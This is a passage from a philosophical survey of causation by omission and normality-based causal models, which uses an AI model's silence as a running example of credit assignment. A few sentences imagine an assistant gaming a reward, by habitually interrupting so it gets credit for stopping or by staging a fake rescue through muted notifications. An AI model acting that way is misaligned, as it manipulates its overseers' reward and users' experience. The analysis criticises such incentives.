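In one version, he would have watered the plant if he hadn't eaten the biscuit. The plant's death therefore depends on his eating the biscuit, but it seems wrong to say that eating a biscuit killed a plant. In the other version, if he hadn't eaten the biscuit, he would have gone for a walk in the cold and got a stomach ache anyway. But if he had watered the plant, he wouldn't have got one, so the stomach ache depends on his failure to water the plant, which again seems to be the wrong cause.

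An assistant could get credit in the same way. If it spent the afternoon sorting the user's files, and would otherwise have interrupted the user, then the user's satisfaction depends on the sorting.

One possible remedy is to require that causes be proportional to their effects, meaning neither too specific nor too general. Eating the biscuit is too specific to be the cause of the plant's death, because the plant would have died whatever the Prince did instead of watering it. Not watering the plant is too general to be the cause of his stomach ache, because he could have gone to the theatre instead of watering it and had no stomach ache. Weslake reformulates the requirement so that it gives these results, but then finds a new problem, which he calls cheap sufficiency. Eating the biscuit was enough for a stomach ache, but so was the less specific condition "eating the biscuit or walking in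 the cold", so eating the biscuit fails the requirement. One can construct such a condition for any effect by joining with "or" everything that would have been enough to produce it.

Another remedy is to treat causation as contrastive, so that one thing rather than another causes one outcome rather than another. If someone eats a biscuit instead of watering a plant and the plant dies, then on this view eating the biscuit rather than watering the plant caused the plant to die rather than survive. Weslake thinks this could give a sound rule for when dependence amounts to causation, but it doesn't explain why people reject the plain statement that eating the biscuit caused the plant to die.

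Weslake concludes that the odd statements are true and that people avoid them because better explanations are available. "He didn't water it" explains the plant's death better than "he ate a biscuit", because it covers everything he might have done instead of watering it. "He ate a biscuit" explains the stomach ache better than "he didn't water the plant", because the connection between the biscuit and the ache would survive more changes in circumstances. Weslake therefore moves proportionality from the theory of causation to the theory of explanation. This is a more detailed version of the pragmatic reply, and McGrath's objection about belief seems to apply to it too, since people not only avoid saying that the biscuit killed the plant but also don't believe it.

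Maslen (2020), in *Causation, Absences, and the Prince of Wales*, defends the counterfactual approach differently. If the Prince's eating the biscuit and his not watering the plant go together, they must have a common cause, such as an earlier choice. Inferring that he would have watered the plant if he hadn't eaten the biscuit then means reasoning backwards to a change in that choice, which Lewis's counterfactuals don't normally allow. The same reply could rule out credit for sorting files if a scheduler had chosen between sorting and interrupting. But Maslen sides with the pragmatic reply on the Queen of England problem.

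Adding a contrast doesn't distinguish Barry from Carlos, or one silent system from another. "The assistant's keeping quiet rather than interrupting caused the user to be satisfied rather than annoyed" is true, and it stays true if we replace the assistant with the email program.

Dowe tries to solve the problem with proportionality. He argues that the gardener's failure to water the plant is too specific to be the cause of its death, because the plant would have lived if the Queen had watered it. On his view, the cause was that the plant received no water. Bernstein, in *Two Problems for Proportionality about Omissions*, replies that this compares descriptions at different levels of detail. The original problem was to choose between agents at the same level, the gardener and the Queen, and Dowe's answer picks neither. She also argues that negative properties don't form levels of detail. Aqua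 is a more specific way of being blue, but neither "not aqua" nor "not blue" is a more specific way of being the other.

In the assistant's case, Dowe's approach would identify a single cause, the fact that nobody interrupted the user. One cause is easier to accept than forty, but no individual system gets credit unless the designer also adopts a rule for dividing joint credit, such as Shapley values.

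### What would normally have prevented it

McGrath assumes common sense is right about Barry and Carlos and looks for a rule that agrees with it. She calls a type of event a would-be preventer of an outcome if an event of that type would have prevented the outcome. A watering by Barry and a watering by Carlos are both would-be preventers of the plant's death, so she needs a rule that determines which one matters.

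She rejects three candidates for the rule. It can't pick the preventing event that came closest to happening. Larry promises to water plants because he wants to see them die, and his omission is a cause of a plant's death even if a kindly passer-by came much closer to saving it. The rule can't depend on moral duty either. An alarm clock that fails to ring can make someone late, and a hit man's not shooting Mr Big is a cause of Mr Big's boarding a plane, although the hit man had no duty to stop him. Reasonable expectation fails too, because it varies with the evidence. Larry might plant misleading evidence that makes it reasonable to expect an innocent woman, Iris, to do the watering, but that wouldn't make her omission a cause.

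McGrath's own rule relies on what is normal, in the sense of what is supposed to happen. People are supposed to keep promises, alarm clocks to ring on time and hearts to pump blood. What is normal in this sense may be rare, as when tadpoles become frogs, since most are eaten first. The standards can come from morality, design, biology, the laws of nature or habit, and they can conflict. Lobsters are supposed to be on the seabed by biological standards but in the tank by a fishmonger's.

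For outcomes that depend on the omission, her proposal is that an omission causes an outcome if and only if:

- the omission and the outcome both occurred, and
- the omitted event was a normal would-be preventer of the outcome. That is, in the closest worlds where something prevents the outcome, it is normal by some standard actually in force that an event of this type does so.

She adds a clause for knock-on effects. If the plant's death starves a bug that fed on it, Barry's omission is also a cause of the bug's death.

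Barry's promise made it normal for him to save the plant, while nothing made it normal for Carlos to do so. Larry's promise has the same effect even though he habitually breaks his word, because saving the plant has to be normal by only one standard, and the promise supplies it. A standard can also arise from habit alone. If Alan hikes into a forest every week to water a wild plant and then forgets, his forgetting is a cause of its death.

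Beebee considered a similar definition, which counts an absence as a cause if the outcome depends on it and it either is abnormal or violates some norm. She agreed that this fits the way people talk, but rejected it as an account of causation, because what caused what should not depend on human norms or on which of them we apply. Suppose Flora, who waters her neighbour's orchids, always gives up such favours after about a month. Beebee sees no principled way to decide whether it is abnormal for her to stop after thirty days. McGrath's proposal can settle the case, because thirty days of watering set a standard and one standard is enough. But this makes standards very easy to establish, since even a coincidence can set one if it has happened regularly.

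McGrath accepts that her proposal makes causation by omission partly normative. She denies that this makes such causation depend on human purposes, since rain is supposed to arrive in April whether or not anyone wants it. She suggests that even if critics still object, the proposal at least describes when people are willing to call an omission a cause.

The proposal works differently for good outcomes. The normal preventer of a plant's death is usually someone doing what they ought to do. A user's satisfaction, however, would be prevented by something that interfered with it, and the proposal counts the absence of that interference as a cause only if interfering would have been normal for the thing in question. The hit man fits this pattern, and so does Larry, who for once doesn't lie about his age on his birthday. McGrath counts this omission as a cause of the forty-first candle on his cake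 because lying would have been normal by the standard of his past behaviour.

By the same reasoning, an assistant that interrupts people all week and then leaves this user alone gets credit for the quiet afternoon. An assistant that was built to stay quiet while people write, and always has, gets none, because no standard makes interrupting normal for it. The stranger's phone gets none either. McGrath's proposal therefore shortens the list of causes, but it tends to keep the systems with the worst records. It may still describe ordinary speech well, since people do thank a noisy neighbour for a quiet evening. As a rule for rewards, though, it would encourage an assistant to make a habit of interrupting so that it could get credit for stopping.

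### Two revolvers

Several writers, including Halpern and Hitchcock, have summarised McGrath's proposal as the claim that only abnormal absences are causes. Vaassen shows that this is a different view, because McGrath's proposal depends on whether the missing event would have been a normal way to prevent the outcome, not on whether the absence itself is abnormal. The two views have the same implications for Barry and Carlos but different ones for guns.

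A single-action revolver, which the shooter cocks by hand, works like the gun in Schaffer's argument, where pulling the trigger fires the gun by moving the sear away from the hammer. The omission here, the sear not blocking the hammer, seems to be a cause of the shot because it connects the trigger to the hammer in this case of double prevention. But this omission isn't abnormal. Guns are usually uncocked, with the sear blocking nothing, and the sear is supposed to release the hammer once someone pulls the trigger. The simpler claim therefore wrongly excludes the omission as a cause.

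McGrath's proposal counts the sear's not blocking the hammer as a cause of the shot. The normal way for this shot not to happen would have been for the shooter to cock the gun without pulling the trigger, so that the sear held the hammer back. The sear's blocking the hammer is therefore a normal would-be preventer of the shot, even though it was also normal for the sear not to block it.

A double-action revolver, in which a single pull of the trigger both cocks the hammer and releases it, is a problem for McGrath's proposal. The sear could stop the shot only if the mechanism malfunctioned, so it is not a normal would-be preventer, and the proposal does not count its not blocking the hammer as a cause of the shot. Yet this absence plays the same role as it does in the single-action gun. One could reply that a stuck sear is still the most normal thing that might have prevented the shot. Vaassen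 answers with a case in which the sear is the most reliable part of the gun and every other part fails half the time. The release of the hammer still seems to cause the shot in this case.

Both counterexamples depend on the judgment that the missing block is a cause. Vaassen allows that surveys might show that people don't generally share this judgment. Even then, the chain from trigger to shot would have a gap. Skow's view could close the gap for the single-action gun by treating the sear's letting go of the hammer as an event instead of an absence. This is harder to do for the double-action gun, where the sear may never have held the hammer. The judgment is also better supported for guns than for the assistant, whose silence in the running example is not a step in a mechanism leading from some earlier event to the user's satisfaction.

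The simpler claim and McGrath's proposal can also give different results for assistants. Suppose an assistant shows suggestions unless the user switches on a focus mode, and this user always switches it on. Silence in focus mode is normal, so by the simpler claim it doesn't cause the user's satisfaction. By McGrath's proposal it can, because the afternoon could have gone wrong in a normal way, with the user forgetting the switch and the assistant interrupting as designed. If the manufacturer then makes focus mode permanent, only a malfunction could produce an interruption, so by McGrath's proposal the assistant loses its credit, even though the user's afternoon is just as quiet.

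## Normality in structural-equation accounts

McGrath's informal proposal uses what is normal to decide which omissions are causes, but the equation for the assistant's afternoon does not include that information. Several philosophers and computer scientists have therefore added normality to the formal definition of actual causation. They also did so because two situations can have the same equations even though most people judge their causes differently.

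### Same equations, different judgments

Suppose lightning strikes a forest just as an arsonist drops a lit match there, and either would have been enough to start a fire. The equation is F = max(L, M), where L stands for the lightning, M for the match and F for the fire, so F is 1 if L or M is 1. Halpern and Hitchcock analyse this case with the 2005 version of the Halpern-Pearl definition, which lets the modeller change other variables within limits. The lightning is a cause because the fire would have depended on it if the arsonist had not dropped the match. The match is a cause by the same reasoning.

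Suppose an assassin plans to poison a man's coffee but decides against it. A bodyguard has put an antidote in the coffee, and the man drinks it and survives. Let R be 1 if the assassin refrains, B be 1 if the bodyguard adds the antidote, and V be 1 if the victim survives. The equation is V = max(R, B), which has the same form as the forest-fire equation. The definition therefore counts the antidote as a cause of the man's survival, because his survival would have depended on it if the coffee had contained poison. Most people disagree, since there was no poison to neutralise, and philosophers call this kind of case bogus prevention.

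Under Halpern's simpler 2015 definition, the modeller can't add the poison. Only the lightning and the match together count as a cause of the fire, and only the antidote and the change of heart together count as a cause of survival, so the two cases still get the same analysis.

Halpern and Hitchcock call this the problem of isomorphism, after the mathematical term for structures that match part by part. It affects any definition that uses only the equations. They also want to explain why people who agree on the equations still disagree about omissions. To address both problems, they make actual causation depend on the equations together with a view of what is normal.

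### Ranking worlds by how normal they are

An extended causal model, as Halpern and Hitchcock define it, consists of an ordinary structural-equation model and a normality ordering. It works as follows:

1. A world gives each variable in the model a value. The assistant model has eight worlds, which one can write as triples (G, I, S). A world doesn't have to obey the equation. In (1, 0, 0), for example, the work goes well and nothing interrupts it, but the user is unhappy anyway.
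2. The ordering compares worlds. "s ⪰ t" means that world s is at least as normal as world t. Every world is at least as normal as itself, and if s ⪰ t and t ⪰ u, then s ⪰ u. If s ⪰ t but not t ⪰ s, then s is strictly more normal, written s ≻ t. If both hold, the worlds are equally normal, written s ≡ t.
3. A candidate counts as a cause only if it has a witness that is at least as normal as the actual world. The rest of the Halpern-Pearl definition stays the same.
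4. If several candidates pass, the one with the more normal witness is the better cause. Where a candidate has more than one witness, its most normal witness counts.

Mathematicians call this kind of ordering a partial preorder. It is partial because some pairs of worlds may be incomparable, or unranked relative to each other, which is different from being equally normal.

The account gives rough guidelines for using typical values to order worlds by normality. One world is more normal than another if some of its values are more typical and none are less typical. If each world is more typical than the other in some respect, the two are incomparable unless there is a special reason to rank them. Variables also typically obey their equations, so the consequences of typical values are themselves typical.

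The normality ordering determines only whether we can use a possibility to show that something was a cause. It doesn't affect what would have happened. Even if interruptions are very abnormal, the equation still implies that an interruption would have spoiled the afternoon.

The idea comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller, who observed that when people imagine an event not happening, they tend to change something exceptional in the events that led to it rather than something routine. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) gives the example of a man who leaves work at 5:30 as usual and gets home ten minutes late because of unusually bad traffic. People blame the traffic, although he would also have been on time if he had left at 5:20.

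The bodyguard no longer gets credit for the victim's survival, because the witness fails the normality test. Typically nobody puts poison or antidote in coffee. The actual world has antidote but no poison, and the witness has poison but no antidote. Each has one typical and one atypical value, so the two worlds are incomparable in normality. The assassin's change of heart has the same witness, so it isn't a cause either, a result that Halpern and Hitchcock don't find especially counterintuitive. The victim's survival therefore has no cause in this model. The lightning and the match both remain causes of the forest fire, because a world with neither is more normal than the actual one.

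Grading causes by normality makes one person's causal role depend on how other people behave. Suppose Anne negligently spills petrol, and Bob throws a cigarette into it and starts a fire. The analysis assumes that Bob's failing to notice the petrol would be less atypical than Anne's negligence, and that malice on his part would be more atypical. Anne does the same thing in either case, but if Bob didn't notice the petrol, she is the better cause, because removing her negligence leaves a more normal world than removing his act would. If he threw the cigarette maliciously, he is the better cause.

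### Four views of a neglected garden

Halpern and Hitchcock apply the method to omissions with a story about flowers. A homeowner is on holiday in hot, dry weather, her neighbour doesn't water her flowers, and they die. H is 1 if the weather is hot, W is 1 if the neighbour waters the flowers, and D is 1 if they die:

D = H × (1 − W)

This is the assistant equation with heat in place of good work, watering in place of interference and death in place of satisfaction. In triples (H, W, D), the actual world is (1, 0, 1). The witness for the heat is (0, 0, 0), where the weather is cool and the flowers live. The witness for the neighbour's omission is (1, 1, 0), where the weather is hot but the neighbour waters them. Different orderings of these three worlds give the four main philosophical positions on omissions:

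| Position | Ordering | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions are never causes (Beebee, Moore) | (0,0,0) ≻ (1,0,1) ≻ (1,1,0) | Only the heat is a cause |
| Omissions have a secondary status (Dowe, Hall) | (0,0,0) ≻ (1,1,0) ⪰ (1,0,1) | Both are causes, but the heat is a better one |
| Omissions are full causes (Lewis) | (0,0,0) ≡ (1,1,0) ⪰ (1,0,1) | Both are equally good causes |
| It depends on what the neighbour was supposed to do (McGrath) | (1,1,0) ⪰ (1,0,1) if she had promised to water them; (1,0,1) ≻ (1,1,0) if nothing obliged her to | The omission is a cause only if she had promised |

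The ordering for the strictest position treats absences as typical in all circumstances. This requires a clear line between doing something and not doing it, which the authors doubt always exists. If an action hero survives poison gas by holding her breath, one could call that an act or merely the absence of breathing. The ordering for Lewis's position has the familiar problem that it makes every other neighbour's omission a cause too.

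The normality orderings match each side's verdicts better than its reasons. Beebee denies that the neighbour's omission caused anything because it wasn't an event, and she would say the same in a town where everyone waters everyone else's flowers. Hall thinks there are two kinds of causation, which is different from ranking one cause above another. So the flower model shows that people can agree on the equation and disagree about the omission without contradiction, but it doesn't show that their disagreement is about what is normal.

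### Three verdicts on the assistant

In the assistant's case, the actual world is (1, 0, 1), and the witness for I = 0 is (1, 1, 0). The two worlds differ only in the interruption and its effect on the user, so the verdict depends on how normal it would have been for the assistant to interrupt.

If interfering is abnormal, perhaps because the assistant's makers built it to keep quiet while people write, the witness is less normal than the actual world and the silence is not a cause of the user's satisfaction. If interfering and keeping quiet are equally normal, the witness is as normal as the actual world and the silence is a cause. If people expect the assistant to interfere, the witness is more normal than the actual world and the silence has a stronger claim to be a cause.

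The middle verdict depends on the words "at least as normal". Halpern first considered requiring the witness to be strictly more normal than what happened, but dropped this because of elections like the six-to-five one. If all voting patterns are equally normal, no witness meets that requirement, so none of the winner's six votes would be a cause of the victory. Under the stricter rule, an assistant that was as likely to speak as not would get no credit for keeping quiet.

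So far the user's own work has stayed in the background. The witness for G = 1 is (0, 0, 0), in which the work goes badly and the user is dissatisfied. In the flower model the heat passed the test because cool weather was at least as normal. But a competent writer's work normally goes well. If so, (0, 0, 0) is less normal than the actual world, and the good work fails the test as well. Applying the authors' guidelines to each combination gives these causes of the user's satisfaction:

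| | Good work is unusual | Good and bad work are equally normal | Good work is normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interfering is abnormal | Good work only | Good work only | Neither |
| Interfering and silence are equally normal | Both, good work better | Both equally | Silence only |
| Interfering is expected | Both, unranked | Both, silence better | Silence only |

The top right cell describes the afternoon that most users and designers would want, with a competent user and an unobtrusive assistant, yet nothing in the model caused the satisfaction. Treating the good work and the silence as a joint cause doesn't help, because every possible witness is still less normal than what happened. In general, a witness is a world in which the outcome fails, so if the actual world is more normal than every such world, the outcome has no actual cause in the model.

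The bottom right cell has the stranger result that when a competent user writes a good report and an assistant that usually interrupts does not, the assistant's silence is the only cause of the user's satisfaction. McGrath's proposal already favoured systems with a record of interrupting, and here the user who did the work also loses the credit to such a system.

Active help raises the same problem. Suppose an assistant always corrects the date on an invoice when the user gets it wrong. A world in which it leaves the mistake is less normal than the actual one, so by this test the assistant doesn't cause the invoice to be right. But an assistant that corrects only one wrong date in ten counts as a cause when it does so.

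### The defence of selective causes

A referee for Halpern and Hitchcock raised the related worry that a typical event whose absence would be atypical could never count as a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock had already accepted this result for oxygen. A fire needs both a lit match and oxygen, but people take oxygen for granted, so a world without it is very abnormal and only the match is a cause. In a laboratory chamber that normally contains no oxygen, oxygen can be a cause.

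They reply that there are two notions of cause. The first counts everything the outcome depends on as a cause, and they say it is the right one for the equations, which describe objective features of the world. They regard the second, actual causation, as a more specialised notion that people use to assign responsibility after the fact. They cite an argument by Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe that its selectivity makes it useful, because it picks out good places to intervene when something needs correcting. Lewis's practical reasons for leaving some causes unmentioned thus become part of the definition of actual causation.

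The authors use the same distinction to answer critics who say that normality makes causation subjective, vague or dependent on social rules. They accept this for actual causation but not for the equations. They also don't think people may choose any ordering they like. For example, a lawyer who argues that a defendant did or didn't cause some harm has to defend her assumptions about what was normal.

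This defence is reasonable if the aim is to explain an outcome to someone, since there may be nothing to single out when an afternoon goes well as usual. It is less convincing if the aim is to reward an agent for causing good states. After a good afternoon, a designer wants the assistant to behave the same way tomorrow. Rewarding only departures from the usual gives the assistant a reason to avoid becoming reliable.

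### Ways to restore the credit

Halpern has an example in which routine good conduct does get credit. A hospital has 100 doctors, any of whom could treat a patient called Billy, but only the first is assigned to him. Halpern gives each world a number, with higher numbers for less normal worlds:

- 0: no doctor is assigned to Billy and none treats him.
- 1: one doctor is assigned to him and treats him.
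- 2: one doctor is assigned to him and nobody treats him.
- 3: one doctor is assigned to him and a different one treats him.

If nobody treats Billy, the actual world has rank 2. The witness for the assigned doctor's omission has rank 1, so that omission is a cause of Billy's staying ill. The witnesses for the other 99 doctors' omissions have rank 3, so those omissions are not causes. This neatly solves the problem of too many omissions. If the assigned doctor does treat Billy, her treatment is a cause of his recovery, even though assigned doctors typically treat their patients. This is because the modeller may also change the assignment, which leads to the rank 0 world, where Billy has no doctor and stays ill.

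Under the same method, an assistant that translates a document whenever someone asks gets credit for the translation. Its action is a cause of the user having a translation, because the witness can be the ordinary situation in which nobody asked and nobody translated anything. Silence can also count as a cause, as with the earlier assistant that stays quiet only in focus mode. If most people leave focus mode off, a world with focus mode off and an interruption is more normal than the actual one. This doesn't work for an assistant that is always quiet, since no setting makes an interruption typical. The method also requires the 2005 definition, because under Halpern's simpler one the modeller couldn't change the assignment, so the doctor's treatment wouldn't count as a cause on its own.

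Halpern and Hitchcock suggest another repair for the case of a dam that holds during abnormally heavy rain and so spares a town from a flood. Dams typically hold, so it seems that the dam's holding can't have saved the town. But what is typical for a dam may depend on the rain. A modeller who says that a break in such heavy rain wouldn't be atypical can count the dam's holding as a cause. Similarly, an assistant could get credit for staying silent while dozens of alerts were coming in, if assistants of its kind typically pass some of them on. Rewarding restraint under pressure seems right, but an assistant still gets no credit for staying silent when few alerts arrive.

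A more drastic change drops the requirement that the witness be at least as normal as the actual world and keeps only the grading. The user's good work and the assistant's silence are then both causes on the ideal afternoon. Their witnesses, (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), each contain one atypical value, so neither is the better cause. The change also restores credit to the assistant that always corrects invoice dates.

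But the requirement also excluded the bodyguard. Without the requirement, his antidote is again a cause of the victim's survival, and grading can't rank it below the assassin's change of heart because the two have the same witness. All forty silent programs from the earlier example also become causes again, and the best cause among them is whichever program would most normally have interrupted. Grading alone therefore preserves credit for routine conduct, but precautions that nobody needed have to be handled by some other method.

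### Where to put the defaults

Accounts that use normality apply it to different things. Halpern applies it to worlds and gives each one a numerical rank, so any two worlds are comparable. For the bodyguard case, he suggests rank 0 for coffee with neither poison nor antidote, rank 1 for coffee with one of them, and rank 2 for coffee with both. He concludes that the antidote isn't a cause because the witness, with poison and no antidote, is less normal than the actual world, with antidote and no poison. But both worlds have rank 1, so normality doesn't rule out the witness. His conclusion needs the extra assumption that poison is less normal than antidote. He and Hitchcock later adopted a partial ordering, which avoids this comparison.

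Hitchcock (2007), in *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason*, replaces the distinction between events and absences with one between the default outcome of a process and deviant ones. The two distinctions usually match, but not always. Hitchcock calls a network of variables leading from a candidate cause to an effect self-contained if, roughly, no variable in it departs from its default unless an earlier one has. In a self-contained network, one event causes another if and only if the second depends on the first. He calls dependence outside such networks parasitic, including dependence on omissions, and doesn't decide whether it is real causation. He suspects that no single coherent concept lies behind people's judgments, and would rather explain how omissions resemble and differ from standard causes.

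In an article from the same year, Hall also assigns default values to variables. He tests for dependence in what he calls a reduction of the situation, roughly a simpler version in which some variables that had departed from their defaults are returned to them. He is concerned with protection against threats that never arise. He thinks a neighbourhood patrol causes a family to sleep peacefully if it stops a burglar, but not if there are no burglars that night.

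J. Dmitri Gallow's *Causation, Production, and Dependence* includes default and deviant values in the causal model, alongside the variables and equations. Gallow begins with a relation of production that fits the least controversial cases of causation. Whether this relation holds can depend on the choice of model, so he weakens it until it no longer does, and he identifies causation with the weakened relation. Similar independence from the choice of model would be valuable in a reward, because otherwise an assistant could gain or lose credit when an engineer added a variable, even though the events were the same.

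A staged rescue shows why ranking whole worlds by normality can matter. Two bodyguards want to look as though they have foiled a poisoning. One puts an antidote in the victim's drink, and the other adds poison only after seeing the antidote go in. If the modeller holds the poison fixed, removing the antidote kills the victim, so even the simplest Halpern-Pearl definition counts the antidote as a cause of survival. Most people disagree, because without the antidote there would have been no poison.

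Calling both substances atypical doesn't help, because the witness still has one fewer atypical value than the actual world. Halpern and Hitchcock therefore also rank the ways the poison could depend on the antidote. It is most typical for the second bodyguard never to add poison, less typical to add it only once the antidote is in, and least typical to add it regardless. The witness requires the least typical of these, so it is no longer more normal than the actual world, and the antidote no longer gets credit. An assistant could similarly stage a rescue by muting the user's notifications and then sending fifty of them because they are muted.

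### Doing without defaults

In *Cause without Default* (2017), Thomas Blanchard and Schaffer argue that normality affects causal judgments because of general biases in human thinking. They point out that people make similar mistakes about probability, but nobody would add defaults to the mathematics of probability to account for them. They also object that the normality ordering is close to a free parameter, which a theorist can adjust to get any answer. They propose to solve the bodyguard problem with a better model.

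The forest-fire equation leaves out whether the antidote ever neutralised any poison. Let N be 1 if it did. There are now two equations:

N = (1 − R) × B

V = max(R, N)

In the actual case, there is no poison (R = 1) and the antidote is given (B = 1), so no poison is neutralised (N = 0) and the victim survives (V = 1). His survival depends on the antidote only if we add the poison by setting R to 0. But the 2005 definition also requires that he still survive in that case with the antidote in place and N held at its actual value of 0. He would die, so the antidote is not a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock mention this solution and call it arguably preferable to their own.

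Adding a variable to the model also treats routine precautions better than the normality requirement does. Nappo (2016), in *Causal Models and Default*, describes engineers who activate a system every day to clear a railway line, even when they are fairly sure that nothing is blocking it. One day the system removes an obstacle, and the train gets through. Nappo judges that activating the system caused the train to arrive. The normality requirement implies that it didn't, because not activating the system would have been abnormal. Under the model with an extra variable for whether the system removed an obstacle, the engineers get credit only on the day of the obstacle. By the same reasoning, an assistant that backs up a draft every minute would get credit when the computer crashed.

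Nappo relies here on his own judgment, not a survey. A defender could also say that clearing a line always departs from some default, such as the engineers doing nothing. Nappo answers that if theorists can always find a suitable default once they know the right verdict, the theory predicts very little. His example of a switch that sends trains either way at random is less troubling, since a fifty-fifty chance seems a good reason to rank the two settings equally.

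Nappo also offers a case in which the normality ordering seems to give the wrong verdict. Suzy throws a ball to Billy. There is a transparent partition between them, but Billy's dog catches the ball before it reaches the partition. In a simple model, the partition counts as a cause of Billy's not getting the ball, because a world with neither partition nor dog is more normal. Adding variables for the ball's hitting the partition and its being in the dog's mouth solves the problem without any appeal to normality, although Nappo thinks it makes no difference. The ball never hit the partition, and if the modeller holds that fact fixed and removes the dog, Billy gets the ball, so the partition no longer counts as a cause.

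Blanchard and Schaffer require a model to include the essential structure of a situation. McDonald, in *Essential Structure for Causal Models*, thinks this requirement leaves too much to intuition and replaces it with the rule that a model may leave out full mediators but must include every partial one. A variable mediates between a cause and an effect if it appears between them in the equations. It mediates fully if the cause then drops out of the equation for the effect. "The rock hits the window" fully mediates between the throw and the broken window, because the throw makes no further difference once the rock has hit. The variable N mediates only partially between the assassin's choice and the victim's survival, because R and N both appear in the equation for V.

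She has several reasons for avoiding defaults. There are many kinds of norm, and a complete theory would need a way to weigh them when they conflict. If an office rule about who may take pens helps determine what caused what, causation depends on people's minds and language. She also cites Blanchard and Schaffer's argument that defaults make the theory psychologically implausible.

Her rule isn't meant to solve the problem of omissions, and it doesn't help with the assistant's silence. An interruption breaks the user's concentration, and that spoils the user's mood. If the interruption affects mood only through concentration, the model can leave concentration out. The equation S = G × (1 − I) is then still acceptable, and the silence is a cause along with the good work. So are the silences of the email program, the neighbour and everyone else who could have interrupted. McDonald notes that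 Blanchard and Schaffer use a separate rule about models to deal with omissions.

Nappo doubts that any such rule can avoid normality. Defenders of structural equations have proposed including only events that the modeller is willing to take seriously, which could exclude the Queen from a model of the gardener's neglected plants. But a modeller who finds it absurd to include the Queen is already relying on a view of what queens normally do. Nappo thinks normality helps people pick out causes from background conditions, and that in many examples the storyteller has done this before anyone writes an equation. A designer makes the same kind of choice by leaving the neighbour's doorbell out of the assistant model, and so never has to decide whether to credit the neighbour.

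## How people judge credit and blame for omissions

According to Halpern and Hitchcock, if an outcome depended equally on two people and only one of them broke a rule, the rule-breaker is the better cause. Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser had already found that people judge this way in a 2008 experiment about pens. Many later studies build on that experiment.

### The missing pens

Participants read about a receptionist in a philosophy department who keeps pens on her desk. Administrators are allowed to take them and professors are supposed to buy their own, but both groups take them. One morning Professor Smith and an administrator each take a pen. Later that day the receptionist needs to write down an important message and has no pen left. Participants rated how much they agreed that each person had caused the problem, on a scale from −3 to +3. The average was 2.2 for the professor and −1.2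 for the administrator.

According to Bebb and Beebee's *Causal selection and egalitarianism*, the sample was 18 undergraduates. Many researchers have since found the same effect with other stories and more varied participants, and Bebb and Beebee consider it one of the most robust results in experimental philosophy.

The size of the effect is less certain. When Justin Sytsma, Jonathan Livengood and David Rose repeated the experiment in 2010, the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7 were 4.05 for the professor and 2.51 for the administrator. Since 4 is neutral, people on average didn't agree that the professor had caused the problem. In a version where professors could take pens too, the professor's average fell to 3.0 and the administrator's rose to 3.53, although the administrator had done the same thing. Halpern and Hitchcock conclude that causal judgments are partly comparative.

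The normality ordering also covers what is usual, but the evidence on this point is less favourable to it. In *Two types of typicality*, Sytsma, Livengood and Rose (2012) point out that an action can be usual for a group or usual for the person who does it. They gave 151 people versions of the pen story that differed in whether professors and administrators generally took pens, and the ratings did not differ significantly. The same was true for another 183 people who read the story without the rule about who may take pens.

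A person's own habits affected the ratings, but in the opposite direction from what the normality ordering suggests. In two studies, with 216 and 167 people, participants rated someone who took pens all the time as more of a cause than someone who rarely did. A professor who broke the rule but rarely took pens got a lower average causal rating than an administrator who had permission and took them constantly. Participants might have assumed that the habitual pen-takers had gone back for more before the message arrived, so the researchers rewrote the story to rule this out. The result held with 198 people, and again with 760 people who each read one of 16 versions.

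Sytsma and colleagues explain this with what they call the responsibility view. It holds that when people say someone caused a bad outcome, they usually mean something close to "that person is responsible for it". Someone who jaywalks every day makes an eventual accident more likely than someone who does it once, and so seems more responsible when it happens. If good outcomes work the same way, people would give more credit to an assistant that is always quiet than to one that is quiet for a single afternoon, which is the opposite of the result from the normality ordering. This prediction is a guess, because the studies were about harmful actions.

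Livengood, Sytsma and Rose (2017), in *Following the FAD*, tested the formal theories more directly. They report that the 2005 Halpern-Pearl definition, Hitchcock's theory, and Halpern and Hitchcock's theory all fail to match ordinary judgments in several variations on a simple story. They think the responsibility view can repair the last two, which use defaults.

### Failing to act

Taking a pen is an action, and people might judge omissions differently. In 2007, Livengood and Edouard Machery looked for evidence that ordinary people regard omissions as causes and didn't find any.

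Randolph Clarke and colleagues later tested a story about two drivers. Greta has a green light at a crossroads, and Rachel has a red one but isn't paying attention. Neither brakes, and they collide. Henne, Pinillos and De Brigard (2016), in *Cause by Omission and Norm*, report that people agreed more readily that Rachel's not braking was one of the causes than that Greta's was. They add that this difference is only relative, since people could rate Rachel's omission higher and still reject both as causes. McGrath proposes that whether an omission is a cause depends on what was supposed to happen. To support this, the results would have to show that people accept some omissions as causes and reject others.

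Henne and his colleagues tested this with an invented sport called Bash Ball. Zach doesn't tell his teammate Harmon where an opponent is standing, and the opponent knocks Harmon out of the game. Of the 58 people in the analysis, half read that the rules allowed Zach to speak, so a good teammate would have done so, and half read that the rules forbade it. In both versions, Harmon would have stayed in the game if Zach had spoken. Zach's silence caused Harmon to go out, according to 21 of the 29 people who read that he was allowed to speak and 7 of the 29 who read that he wasn't.

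In another experiment, with 65 people, a machine breaks down because neither Janet nor Kate oils it. Oiling it is Janet's job in both versions of the story. When Kate was the official backup, 95% of participants said that Janet's omission caused the breakdown and 92% said that Kate's did. When oiling the machine had nothing to do with Kate, 96% named Janet's omission but only 21% named Kate's. Janet's figure hardly changed when Kate also failed in her duty, so people don't treat causation as a fixed quantity to be divided between them.

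A well-behaved assistant is more like the Kate who has no duty than the Kate who neglects one, because the outcome depends on her doing nothing and she is right not to act. If people judged good outcomes as they judged this breakdown, only about one in five would say that the assistant's silence caused the user's satisfaction.

Henne and colleagues also ran an experiment on actions, whose results fit poorly with measuring credit by dependence. Scott and Frederick each take a dollar from a jar that holds two, against the house rules, and Kathy then can't buy milk. If the milk costs one dollar, Kathy could have bought it if either man had left his dollar. If it costs two, both men would have had to leave theirs. The 121 participants rated each man as more of a cause in the second case, at about 6.1 out of 7 compared with 5.1 in the first. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility ranks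 the cases the opposite way, giving each man 1 when the milk costs one dollar and 1/2 when it costs two.

### Causing or allowing

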